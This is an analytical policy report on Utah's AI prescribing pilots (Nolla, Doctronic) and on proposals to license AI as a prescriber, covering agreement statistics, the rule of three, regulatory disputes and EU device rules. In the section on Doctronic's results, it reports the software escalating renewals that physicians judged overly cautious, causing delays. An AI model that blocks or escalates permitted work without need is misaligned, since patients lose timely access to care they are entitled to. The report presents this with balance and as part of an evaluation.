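### The first AI-issued initial prescriptions

In October 2026 the state expanded beyond renewals by announcing three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that they could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. One pilot, from August AI, will renew routine prescriptions. Another, from Expect Fitness, will design pelvic-floor exercise programmes for women and will not prescribe drugs. Neither had begun by October 8.

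Nolla Health's pilot is the first in Utah in which AI can issue an initial prescription. The software uses photographs of an adult patient's face and answers to structured questions to assess how severe the patient's acne is, then chooses from a fixed set of treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

Nolla may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause serious birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Because no one has already chosen the patient's drug, Nolla's software makes more of the clinical decision than Doctronic's does. However, a poor choice of acne cream is much less likely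 to injure a patient than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

Accounts of how physicians will supervise Nolla differ.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before issue | One physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| After issue | Daily review, for 500 patients | Weekly review, after at least 95 percent agreement and no missed exclusions in "hundreds of cases" |
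| Sampling | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10 percent, plus every adverse event or disagreement |

The state's version has more reviewers at first but less frequent review later, so neither version is stricter throughout. They are also hard to combine, because a stage with 100 patients would not normally produce hundreds of cases. The state's account should carry more weight on what the state requires, but only the signed agreement can settle the details.

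Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. That would meet the state's 95 percent standard, but software with a true agreement rate of 96 percent would pass Legion's first test only about 3 percent of the time. The lower standard is reasonable here because doctors can sensibly choose different creams for the same patient, so they will disagree more often than they would about continuing a drug that works. The rule that Nolla may not miss any exclusion probably protects patients better than the agreement rate does, because the worst outcome would be treating someone who should have been excluded.

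The state has also strengthened its monitoring. Companies with pilots like Nolla's must report a serious adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then return to approving every case in advance. Outside organisations will test the software and check the companies' figures. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes this outside evaluation as part of the October launch, and State of Utah slides list third-party validation among the improvements to Doctronic's pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also agreed to take part.

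Nolla's position under federal law is weaker than Doctronic's. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's product is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it before the pilot began. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the decision-support exemption. Nolla's software diagnoses acne from photographs, so it would probably be a device even if a dermatologist approved every prescription.

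## What the Doctronic pilot has shown and why it is disputed

Of Utah's prescribing pilots, only Doctronic's has run long enough to produce results. In those results, physicians usually agree with the software, which tends to err toward caution. But most of those physicians work for Doctronic, and they judged the software's decisions largely on information the software had collected.

### A study of 500 other cases

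Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 cases from its telehealth service. According to *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah*, the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99 percent.

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) points out that the study used urgent-care cases, not renewals. When a patient has a sore throat, the clinician has to work out what is causing it. The woman renewing lisinopril already has a diagnosis and a drug, so the clinician has to find out what has changed since the last prescription. The study did not test whether the AI would notice a high potassium result or a drug that another doctor had stopped.

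The 99 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because clinicians can disagree about the cause of many minor infections and still recommend the same rest and fluids.

### Where 91 and 97 percent come from

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Some accounts of it give an agreement rate of 91 percent and others 97 percent. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

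The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. When it recommended renewal, the first physician to review the case agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97 percent figure is the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI, according to the data sheet's wording as reposted by Human Progress.

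The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wants more information, second agrees with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agrees | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician considers it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97 percent figure favours the software because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. A second physician would probably also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. Two physicians would both approve at most 91 percent of the recommended renewals.

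The same figures allow a rough estimate of a more useful measure, how often the software stops a renewal that a physician would stop. The first physicians would have held back 258 of the 1,000 requests, counting the 193 justified escalations and the 65 renewals they questioned. The software escalated 193 of these, or 75 percent. If only the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted count as misses, the rate is 90 percent. Neither rate is alarming in a pilot where a physician approves everything first, but without that approval the renewals it missed would go to the pharmacy.

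Doctronic would also fail the test Utah set for Legion Health, which allows up to four disagreements in the first 250 requests. At 91 percent agreement, Doctronic would have about 22 disagreements, and even at 97 percent it would have seven or eight. Doctronic's contract has no pass mark, so the state will have to decide whether this performance is good enough.

Most of the software's disagreements with physicians about escalation cause delays rather than endanger patients. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. In its data sheet, the state welcomed the software's caution and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Tuning would also make the existing results less informative, because physicians reviewed the decisions of a more cautious version. IDx avoided this problem by having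 a contractor lock its eye-screening software before the trial.

### Results through September

Journalists later obtained figures for January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises an October 22 report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public broadcaster KUER.

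That is about a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 percent in the data sheet. Most likely, many requests ended before the AI reached a decision, perhaps because the patient gave up, failed an identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72 percent of the cases it decided, nearly 1,500 requests must have ended that way. A service meant to improve access would then be losing most of its patients before the AI decided their cases, and the agreement rates would describe only the patients who remained.

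In 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is slightly more than 2 percent if physicians reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, and a higher rate if they reviewed only some. Doctronic has reported 97 percent agreement and no adverse events. Those claims can both be true despite the 13 flagged cases, since a physician can stop an unsafe renewal before it hurts anyone.

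The totals also show that evidence is accumulating slowly. If only renewals completed by the AI count, no more than two drug classes could have reached the 250 renewals needed for the second phase by the end of September. At fewer than 67 renewals a month, all nine classes on the formulary would take almost three years to reach 250, which is nearly the longest a pilot can legally run, even if patients' requests were spread evenly across the classes.

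### What Doctronic's own reviewers can establish

High agreement suggests that the software does not often misread labels, approve excluded drugs or ignore side effects that patients mention, because physicians reading the conversations would probably have noticed. The reviews also show that the software usually collects enough information for a physician to feel comfortable signing.

It is much harder to learn from them whether the renewals were right, because the physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered. If nobody obtains the potassium result of the woman on lisinopril, the AI and the physician can agree and both be wrong. The physicians who asked for laboratory results in the disputed cases may have understood this risk better than the colleagues who overruled them.

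The reviewers' employer also benefits when they agree with the software, because high agreement brings the company closer to working without them. Even an honest physician may lean towards a finished recommendation, as experiments on automation bias have found, and working for the company that made it is unlikely to reduce that tendency.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, makes the more favourable claim that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This would be reassuring if pairs of physicians had independently judged a random sample of requests. However, the published five-month figures cover second opinions only on cases where the first physician had already objected, which are the cases where physicians are most likely to disagree.

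It is uncertain how serious the disagreements are, for a similar reason. In a status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings used a published scale but came from analyses that Doctronic provided.

### Which harms the pilot could detect

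According to the same status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the office. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three helps in judging how reassuring such a record is. If no serious incident occurs in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

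*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case of harm more than 95 percent of the time.

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 | 1,200 |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 500 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30 |

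Doctronic's first nine months belong in the second row at best. A clean record over 600 renewals would make it unlikely that one renewal in 50 causes serious injury, but few people feared a rate that high. It would provide almost no evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, because the pilot would have had a 55 percent chance of seeing no cases. Doctronic would need 30,000 renewals without serious harm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take more than 37 years at its current pace.

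The limits are worse for individual drugs. If one renewal in 50 is for a blood thinner, 600 renewals include 12 of them, and 12 patients without a serious bleed are consistent with a rate above 20 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut overstates the limit slightly when *n* is this small.)

The limits in the table hold only if someone notices each injury, connects it to the renewal and reports it. If only half of serious harms are reported, the limits double. An allergic reaction on the first day would probably be reported, but slowly failing kidneys probably would not, particularly since Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. A patient on apixaban can also bleed even if renewing it was the right decision, so the state would need a comparable group of patients with ordinary renewals to tell whether the AI had made bleeding more common.

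A more basic limit is that a physician approved each renewal before it went out, so the record can't show how many patients the software would have harmed on its own.

### The medical board's call for suspension

Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot from news reports in January. In a letter dated April 20, the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this reassessment, the board warned, patients might stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it and alleged that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety.

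The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that physicians were approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They denied that the state had any financial interest, but the denial did not address Doctronic's. In a footnote, they added that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

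The state had the stronger argument against suspending the pilot in April, because a licensed physician still approved every order. But the board was worried about what would happen once physicians stopped doing so, and on that point the state offered little more than a promise that the software would have to be shown to be safe. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that the officials did not disclose what the earlier reviewers had concluded overall. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told KUER he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

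The two sides also compare the software with different kinds of review. The board described how a careful doctor handles a renewal. In a memo two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said it believes that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests and barely looks at recent test results. If the office is right, the AI might be no worse than current practice. But the office concedes that national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals are limited, so neither side can show what kind of review the AI would replace.

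Relations have since improved. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has backed the call for suspension.

### Physicians' objections and the case for going ahead

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, took a more moderate position in a letter to the board on June 25. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent, peer-reviewed studies of representative patients show that such renewals are safe, effective and fair, but it did not ask Utah to stop the pilot.

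The college argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and that the renewals its colleagues had questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved. It proposed that evaluators look for clinically significant problems the software missed, renewals it wrongly approved or refused, and worse results among underserved groups. This is the only proposal in the dispute that would measure what the board is worried about, but the present pilot is too small to meet such a demanding standard.

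Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, defends the pilot with reservations. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her March article in JAMA Health Forum, calls it a "measured step" with meaningful safeguards that addresses real obstacles, such as cost and a shortage of providers. But she found the pre-launch evidence limited and saw no plan for independent evaluation. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny. The state's slides list her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

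Mello raises a concern that would remain even if every renewal were correct. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in and check on other things. The woman on lisinopril might come in for tablets and leave with a referral for cancer screening. Smith makes a related point from his own practice, where he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Agreement rates don't measure the loss of those visits.

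Doctronic responds that the present system also harms people. Its article *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* cites Bob Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who thinks making patients call and wait for a statin wastes physicians' time and would let AI renew his own. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year, and that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription.

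The state makes a serious argument about access and is right to count the harm of missed treatment. However, Pavelle's 30 percent includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals would help them only a little. The pilot would save lives only if its users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. In its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. It had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

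### Should the software need the patient's health record?

Much of the disagreement about safety comes down to what the software can see. In its May memo, the office listed what a full health record might add to the dispensing data that Doctronic looks up, including:

- laboratory results, blood pressure readings and heart rates over time
- new diagnoses the patient might not mention, such as kidney disease, or bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant
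- a recent pregnancy, which makes some drugs dangerous
- hospital discharge notes showing that a doctor has stopped or changed the medicine.

The office considered three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend those steps and record why any patient declined, but could still serve that patient. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

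The office chose B, partly to keep the service open to people without a regular doctor. It also argued that patients' reasons for declining would help future policy.

The office also justified the softer rule on the grounds that a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out. That safeguard ends in phase two, when the missing record will matter more. Even in phase one it helps less than it seems to, because a physician who has only the AI's notes can't see the missing result either.

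In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic gives two examples of drugs on Doctronic's list that require blood tests for safe use: levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure.

Option B would still be defensible if the state used it to learn how much the records matter. For a random sample of patients who agree, the office could have Doctronic decide on the renewal before retrieving the record. Physicians could then use the record to count the decisions they would change. Recording why other patients declined will show the obstacles to sharing records, but not how often a missing record leads to a wrong renewal.

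### Stricter rules for a few drugs

For some drugs, the office decided that the patient's answers were not enough. It proposed removing flecainide and, for the same reason, other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide.

The screening questions it proposed for patients on anti-clotting drugs cover signs such as unusual bruises, black stools and blood in the urine. Patients can answer most of them well, so asking them is a sensible use of a chatbot.

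The office demands current laboratory results for these drugs, but a patient who declines to share her record may have none on file. The demand therefore brings back a version of Option A for the riskiest drugs on the list. At the visits the office proposed for long-term prednisone, the physician would have to check blood sugar, bone density and whether the steroid has suppressed the adrenal glands.

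It is less certain that all these conditions now apply. The Utah Office of AI Policy's list of changes to Doctronic's contract includes only the removal of flecainide and butalbital and the new rule on advancing by drug group. The slides for the medical board refer more vaguely to better record and continuity-of-care requirements and a clarified process for certain drugs.

### Independent evaluation and the pilot's current phase

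The state has answered one of Mello's criticisms by starting an outside evaluation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are reviewing Doctronic's results. They have less reason than Doctronic's employees to approve of its decisions, but if they read the same conversations without the patients' records, they will miss the same errors. A separate outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, although the state judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

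The public should eventually be able to follow more of the pilot directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to issue a public report with each quarterly report, giving the pilot's current phase and the dates of any changes.

In July, the Associated Press reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but on November 4 Tanner reported that the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two, whereas the signed contract requires physicians to review every renewal after the software sends it. Phase two will provide the first evidence of how the software performs when nobody can stop an order before it is sent, and a 10 percent sample would miss most of its mistakes.

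## Proposals to license AI as a prescriber

Utah's pilots can run for at most three years, and every prescription renewal is still issued under a physician's name. Several proposals would give software, or the company that runs it, lasting authority to prescribe under its own name.

### The federal rule and H.R. 238

Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law". This requirement controls who can authorise the supply of a drug, so an insulin pump can still adjust insulin that a doctor has prescribed. But it is an obstacle to software that renews lisinopril by itself, because states license people to prescribe.

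The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. Under the wording in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a state statute must authorise the technology to prescribe the drug involved, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill accepts several FDA routes, including 510(k) clearance and emergency authorisation.

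The bill keeps the usual division of work between the FDA and the states, but it does not require the FDA's authorisation to cover prescribing. Read literally, it would let a state authorise a program to prescribe lisinopril when the FDA had cleared it only to calculate insulin doses. Device law would probably prevent this, since a new purpose normally requires a new review, but the bill could easily include an explicit requirement.

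Doctronic might meet the first condition, because its agreement with Utah is based on a state statute. It would still need FDA authorisation, which it has not announced. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* showed the bill still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, a year and a half after it was introduced.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to act without Congress. It posted version 2.1 of its model AI Clinical Services Act on September 25, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The main provisions that Nonalgorithmic describes also appear in version 2.0, published in August as the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026).

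The act would create a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The licence would go to a company and specify how independently its AI may work. At level L3, the AI may diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. At L2, a licensed human supervises and "retains intervening ability". A doctor who could stop a renewal but never looks at it might satisfy that wording, so L2 software could also act autonomously. AI at either level may prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

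If a company applies for a licence on March 1, the state has 30 days to identify missing information, after which the application counts as complete. The state then has 90 days, until June 29, to grant or refuse the licence, or 30 days longer if the company's research plan needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company receives a provisional licence once an official swears that the company meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting.

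That automatic licence lasts only 90 days, or until the state decides. The limit makes the provision less alarming, but an L3 company could still treat patients for three months before anyone finished examining its software. A patient who renewed lisinopril on the last day could have tablets for months after the licence lapsed.

An ordinary provisional licence lasts at least two years, unless the company earns an early upgrade. The state may cap patient numbers or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions first. Utah wrote physician review into Doctronic's contract, whereas the model act leaves that decision to the regulator. Some patients can be exempt from limits on patient numbers and location if they consent and a physician attests that they qualify. Those eligible include people with several chronic conditions and residents of areas short of health professionals.

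To gain a full licence, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The aim is sensible, but nobody has good national data on how carefully clinicians handle renewals. A regulator would have to decide whether a prudent clinician checks potassium before renewing lisinopril. If so, software that never sees the result should fail, even if busy doctors often skip the check.

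Under the act, a provider–patient relationship exists when a patient reasonably relies on the licensed service for a health decision. The company then owes the patient a professional duty of care and confidentiality, and can face a civil claim. Another clause limits some damages during the provisional period.

### Does a state licence avoid FDA review?

In a January memo, the Cicero Institute (2026) promised companies a way to deploy highly autonomous products "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". The act therefore offers a Class A licence for services that do not rely on FDA clearance, and describes clinical AI as a professional service rather than a device.

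A state's description does not bind the FDA. By its own terms, the act authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A licence might not protect a company from the agency. The company could argue that its state licence makes it a practitioner "licensed by law", but that would directly test federal law, which Utah has avoided doing. H.R. 238 would decide the question against many such companies, because a licence alone would not meet its conditions.

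Cicero mainly argues that people will use medical AI anyway, and that a licensed service with insurance and reporting duties is safer than an unregulated app. This is persuasive for medical advice, which anyone can already get from a chatbot, but weaker for prescribing, because an unlicensed app cannot send a pharmacy a valid prescription. Cicero also argues that rural hospitals are closing and patients wait too long for specialists. Software that renews prescriptions could improve access, though mostly for patients who already have a diagnosis and a prescription.

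### Idaho and Iowa

Lawmakers in two states considered earlier versions in 2026. Idaho's House Bill 945 appeared on March 25, and Tim Frost of Cicero Action presented it to the House Business Committee two days later. Committee members asked about human oversight and hacking. They voted to hold the bill in committee, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Minutes House Business Committee* (2026).

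Some opponents of the Idaho bill thought it regulated too much. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) objected to the bill's new government board, licence fees, surety bond of at least $50,000 and fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

In Iowa, physicians objected that the bill regulated too little. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that House lawmakers advanced the bill in March, although only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favour. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, wanted a person with health care training to remain as a safety check. Neither state passed its bill, according to Nonalgorithmic.

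The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which distributes model bills to state legislators, has posted the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft. ALEC members must debate and vote on a draft before it can become official policy.

### States that restrict clinical AI

Other states have moved in the opposite direction, mostly with narrow laws. California prohibits companies from having an AI system state or imply that it is a licensed health care provider. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) notes that the relevant licensing board can act on violations. The law restricts claims of licensure, so a chatbot could comply and still give medical advice.

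Texas regulates clinicians' use of AI. According to an AMA review of 2025 laws, practitioners there may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell their patients and stay within the scope of their own licences, which leaves a practitioner in charge. The review also lists new laws on AI in mental health care in Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Illinois went furthest, barring AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own.

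State insurance laws contain the clearest requirement for a human decision. By mid-2025, six states, including Arizona and Maryland, barred insurers from using AI to deny care unless a physician or other qualified professional reviews the decision, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). It would be odd for a state to require human review of these denials but not of prescription renewals, since a mistake in either can leave a patient without the right treatment.

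### Academic proposals for staged licensing

Bressman argues that generative models resemble practitioners more than devices, and has proposed licensing them roughly as states license clinicians. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how such a scheme could work after the initial licence.

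A licence would define the AI's scope of practice. Each health system's AI governance committee would decide which licensed tasks the software could perform locally, much as hospitals decide which procedures a surgeon may perform. The committee would monitor quality and could withdraw a permission or switch off the model. Every year the developer would rerun updated benchmarks for each competence and report clinical results to a board.

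The local stage is the best part of this proposal. A health system could let the software renew lisinopril only at clinics where it can read potassium results, and withdraw that permission if it began to miss abnormal ones. A national examiner could not easily make such distinctions. But Doctronic deals directly with patients, so no hospital committee would decide what it may do. Unless another body took on that role, the companies with the least local supervision would skip the local stage.

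Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Bob Wachter also support licensing. Penn LDI reports that they consider it particularly important for systems that make and carry out plans without human supervision. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. Bressman agrees that licensing would require new federal capabilities. Both proposals conflict with Cicero's plan, which would leave the work to the states.

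### Utah's four long-term models

Unless Utah's legislature changes the law again, Doctronic's agreement must end by October 2028. The state has therefore asked its medical board to help evaluate four models for permanent regulation, which the State of Utah slides call "hypotheses". The slides describe each model in a few words, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Model | The state's description | What it could mean for lisinopril renewals |
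|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | A physician agrees to supervise the software and sets its limits |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and DOPL enforces the rules afterwards | The software earns the authority to renew alone after a supervised period |
| Clinical trial framework | Structured, monitored trials provide the evidence | Researchers compare potassium and blood pressure after AI and ordinary renewals |
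| AI lifecycle management | Oversight covers adverse outcomes, bias and changes in the model's performance throughout its life | The state checks whether errors increase after an update |

Utah could combine several of these proposals. A trial could supply the evidence for a licence, and lifecycle monitoring could follow under whichever model the state chose. The harder choice is between collaborative practice, which keeps a physician responsible, and physician licensure, which would eventually let the software work without one.

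The "digital residency" resembles the three phases in Doctronic's contract, but its first stage would be new because it depends on the FDA, which Utah does not control. The FDA has suggested testing the competencies of generative AI products, but it has not agreed to train or examine prescribers for the states.

### The AMA's objection

In November 2026, the AMA came out against licensing AI as a physician. It said its new policy draws a clear line between AI as a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine.

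The reasoning probably follows policies that American Medical Association (AMA) delegates adopted in June. Under those policies, AI is an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker, and physician oversight, transparency and accountability are essential whenever it is used in patient care, the AMA reported at the time.

The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves some room for autonomous software. In October it published a framework under which AI needs supporting evidence before it can take over clinical functions. Nonalgorithmic found a footnote that defines the framework's term "licensure" as authorisation "to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine." Under the framework, a regulator could therefore authorise software to renew blood-pressure drugs without recognising it as a physician.

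The distinction matters in federal law because, if the AMA's kind of authorisation does not make software a practitioner "licensed by law", a licensed person must still authorise each prescription, at least in name. Physicians would then keep their legal role and probably some of the income that comes with it. The AMA has an interest in that outcome, and a damages cap would help AI companies, but these interests do not make either the AMA's argument or Cicero's wrong.

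### Can a licence discipline software?

Nonalgorithmic objects that a physician's licence binds a person who can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice. Cicero's licence binds a company, but software makes the decision. The company's physician medical director is not automatically liable for what the AI does, and other licensing boards may not restrict reliance on the service.

The objection is right about responsibility, but a regulator could do more to a company than it suggests. The threat of losing a licence would not deter the software itself, but it would deter the owners, who fear losing revenue. States already license pharmacies and hospitals as organisations. Suspending one company's licence would also stop a fault everywhere at once, whereas suspending one doctor does nothing about her colleagues' mistakes.

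Suspending a company's licence could leave thousands of patients without renewals on the same day. Cicero's act requires a plan for winding down the business and transferring patients' data within 72 hours, but patients would still need someone to renew their prescriptions. A regulator that expects this disruption may hesitate to suspend any company. The licence would be easier to enforce if companies also had to arrange for clinicians to take over their patients.

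Holding a medical director more accountable would also help. If a physician had to approve the formulary and escalation rules, and could be disciplined for approving unsafe ones, at least one person would have to explain them, though she would not be responsible for every renewal.

### What happens when the model changes?

Software may change more than a doctor would in the month after passing an examination, because its developer can replace the model overnight. The FDA requires a new submission for significant changes to IDx-DR, and it let UpDoc make changes from a fixed list after testing each one.

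Version 2.0 of Cicero's act imposes no comparable duty to retest a model before an update reaches patients. The company must stay within the specifications it submitted, send the state an annual performance report and disclose serious malfunctions. The state can suspend the licence if performance declines.

Annual reporting could let a rise in errors go unnoticed for months. If a company issues 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises its error rate from 2 to 4 percent ten months before the next report, about 200 additional patients will receive wrong renewals before the report is due. Few of those errors may look like malfunctions, particularly if the harm is a slow rise in potassium. The annual benchmark reruns in the academic proposal would have the same weakness.

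The act also requires companies to keep a snapshot of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But it exempts components the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. If that model misread the patient's answers, investigators could be unable to examine the component they most needed to see.

A regulator could retest prescribing software every time it changes, which a medical board could not do each time a doctor changes her habits. Before each release, the regulator could run the new version on thousands of confidential test cases, at little cost, and compare its answers with the previous version's.

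### Who would examine it?

H.R. 238 would leave the examination largely to the FDA. Cicero would give it to the head of a state licensing division, who could accept accreditation by an outside organisation. The state would also have to recognise most full licences from other states, normally without a new provisional period, unless the other state's rules were materially less protective. One lenient examination could therefore affect patients in many states.

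The examiner would also have limited power to raise the standard later. A new rule or benchmark that materially restricts AI providers would need six votes, two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board. Four seats go to people with expertise in fields such as technology, ethics or health administration. Together, those four could block such a rule or benchmark even if every clinician and the public member supported it. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) proposed an 11-member board with the same two-thirds rule, so its four at-large members could also have blocked restrictions.

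Even with six votes, the state must produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients. At Doctronic's pace, a two-year provisional period would produce about 1,600 renewals, and software that seriously harmed one patient in 530 could still complete it with no serious harm recorded. The state would then have no evidence of danger, even though the company had not shown that its software was safe, and the act presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk.

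An examiner could reduce this problem by requiring proof before granting the licence, including a test with enough made-up renewal requests which the software should refuse.

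## Prescribing software under European, British and Chinese rules

American proposals to license AI have to get around a federal rule that only a licensed practitioner can authorise a prescription. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China also reserve prescribing for people, but through different laws.

Suppose a company offers the same renewal service in Berlin, Leeds and Guangzhou. A chatbot asks the woman on lisinopril about her health, checks her last prescription and sends a pharmacy a renewal at the same dose. Doctors read a sample of the renewals afterwards.

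### The European device class

The EU has no general exemption for decision support like the one Congress created in 2016. In a 2017 case about a Philips program that helped hospital doctors prescribe, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body. Software that approves a prescription renewal is at least as clearly a medical device.

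The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out the rules for classifying devices in an annex. Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the highest, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

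A literal reading of Rule 11 could put software for almost any prescription drug in class III, because even lisinopril can contribute to a fatal heart rhythm in a patient with high potassium. Under EU guidance, which is not legally binding and was last updated in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025), the class depends instead on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines her care. Software that renews prescriptions autonomously would probably be in class IIb for stable high blood pressure and could be in class III for a blood thinner.

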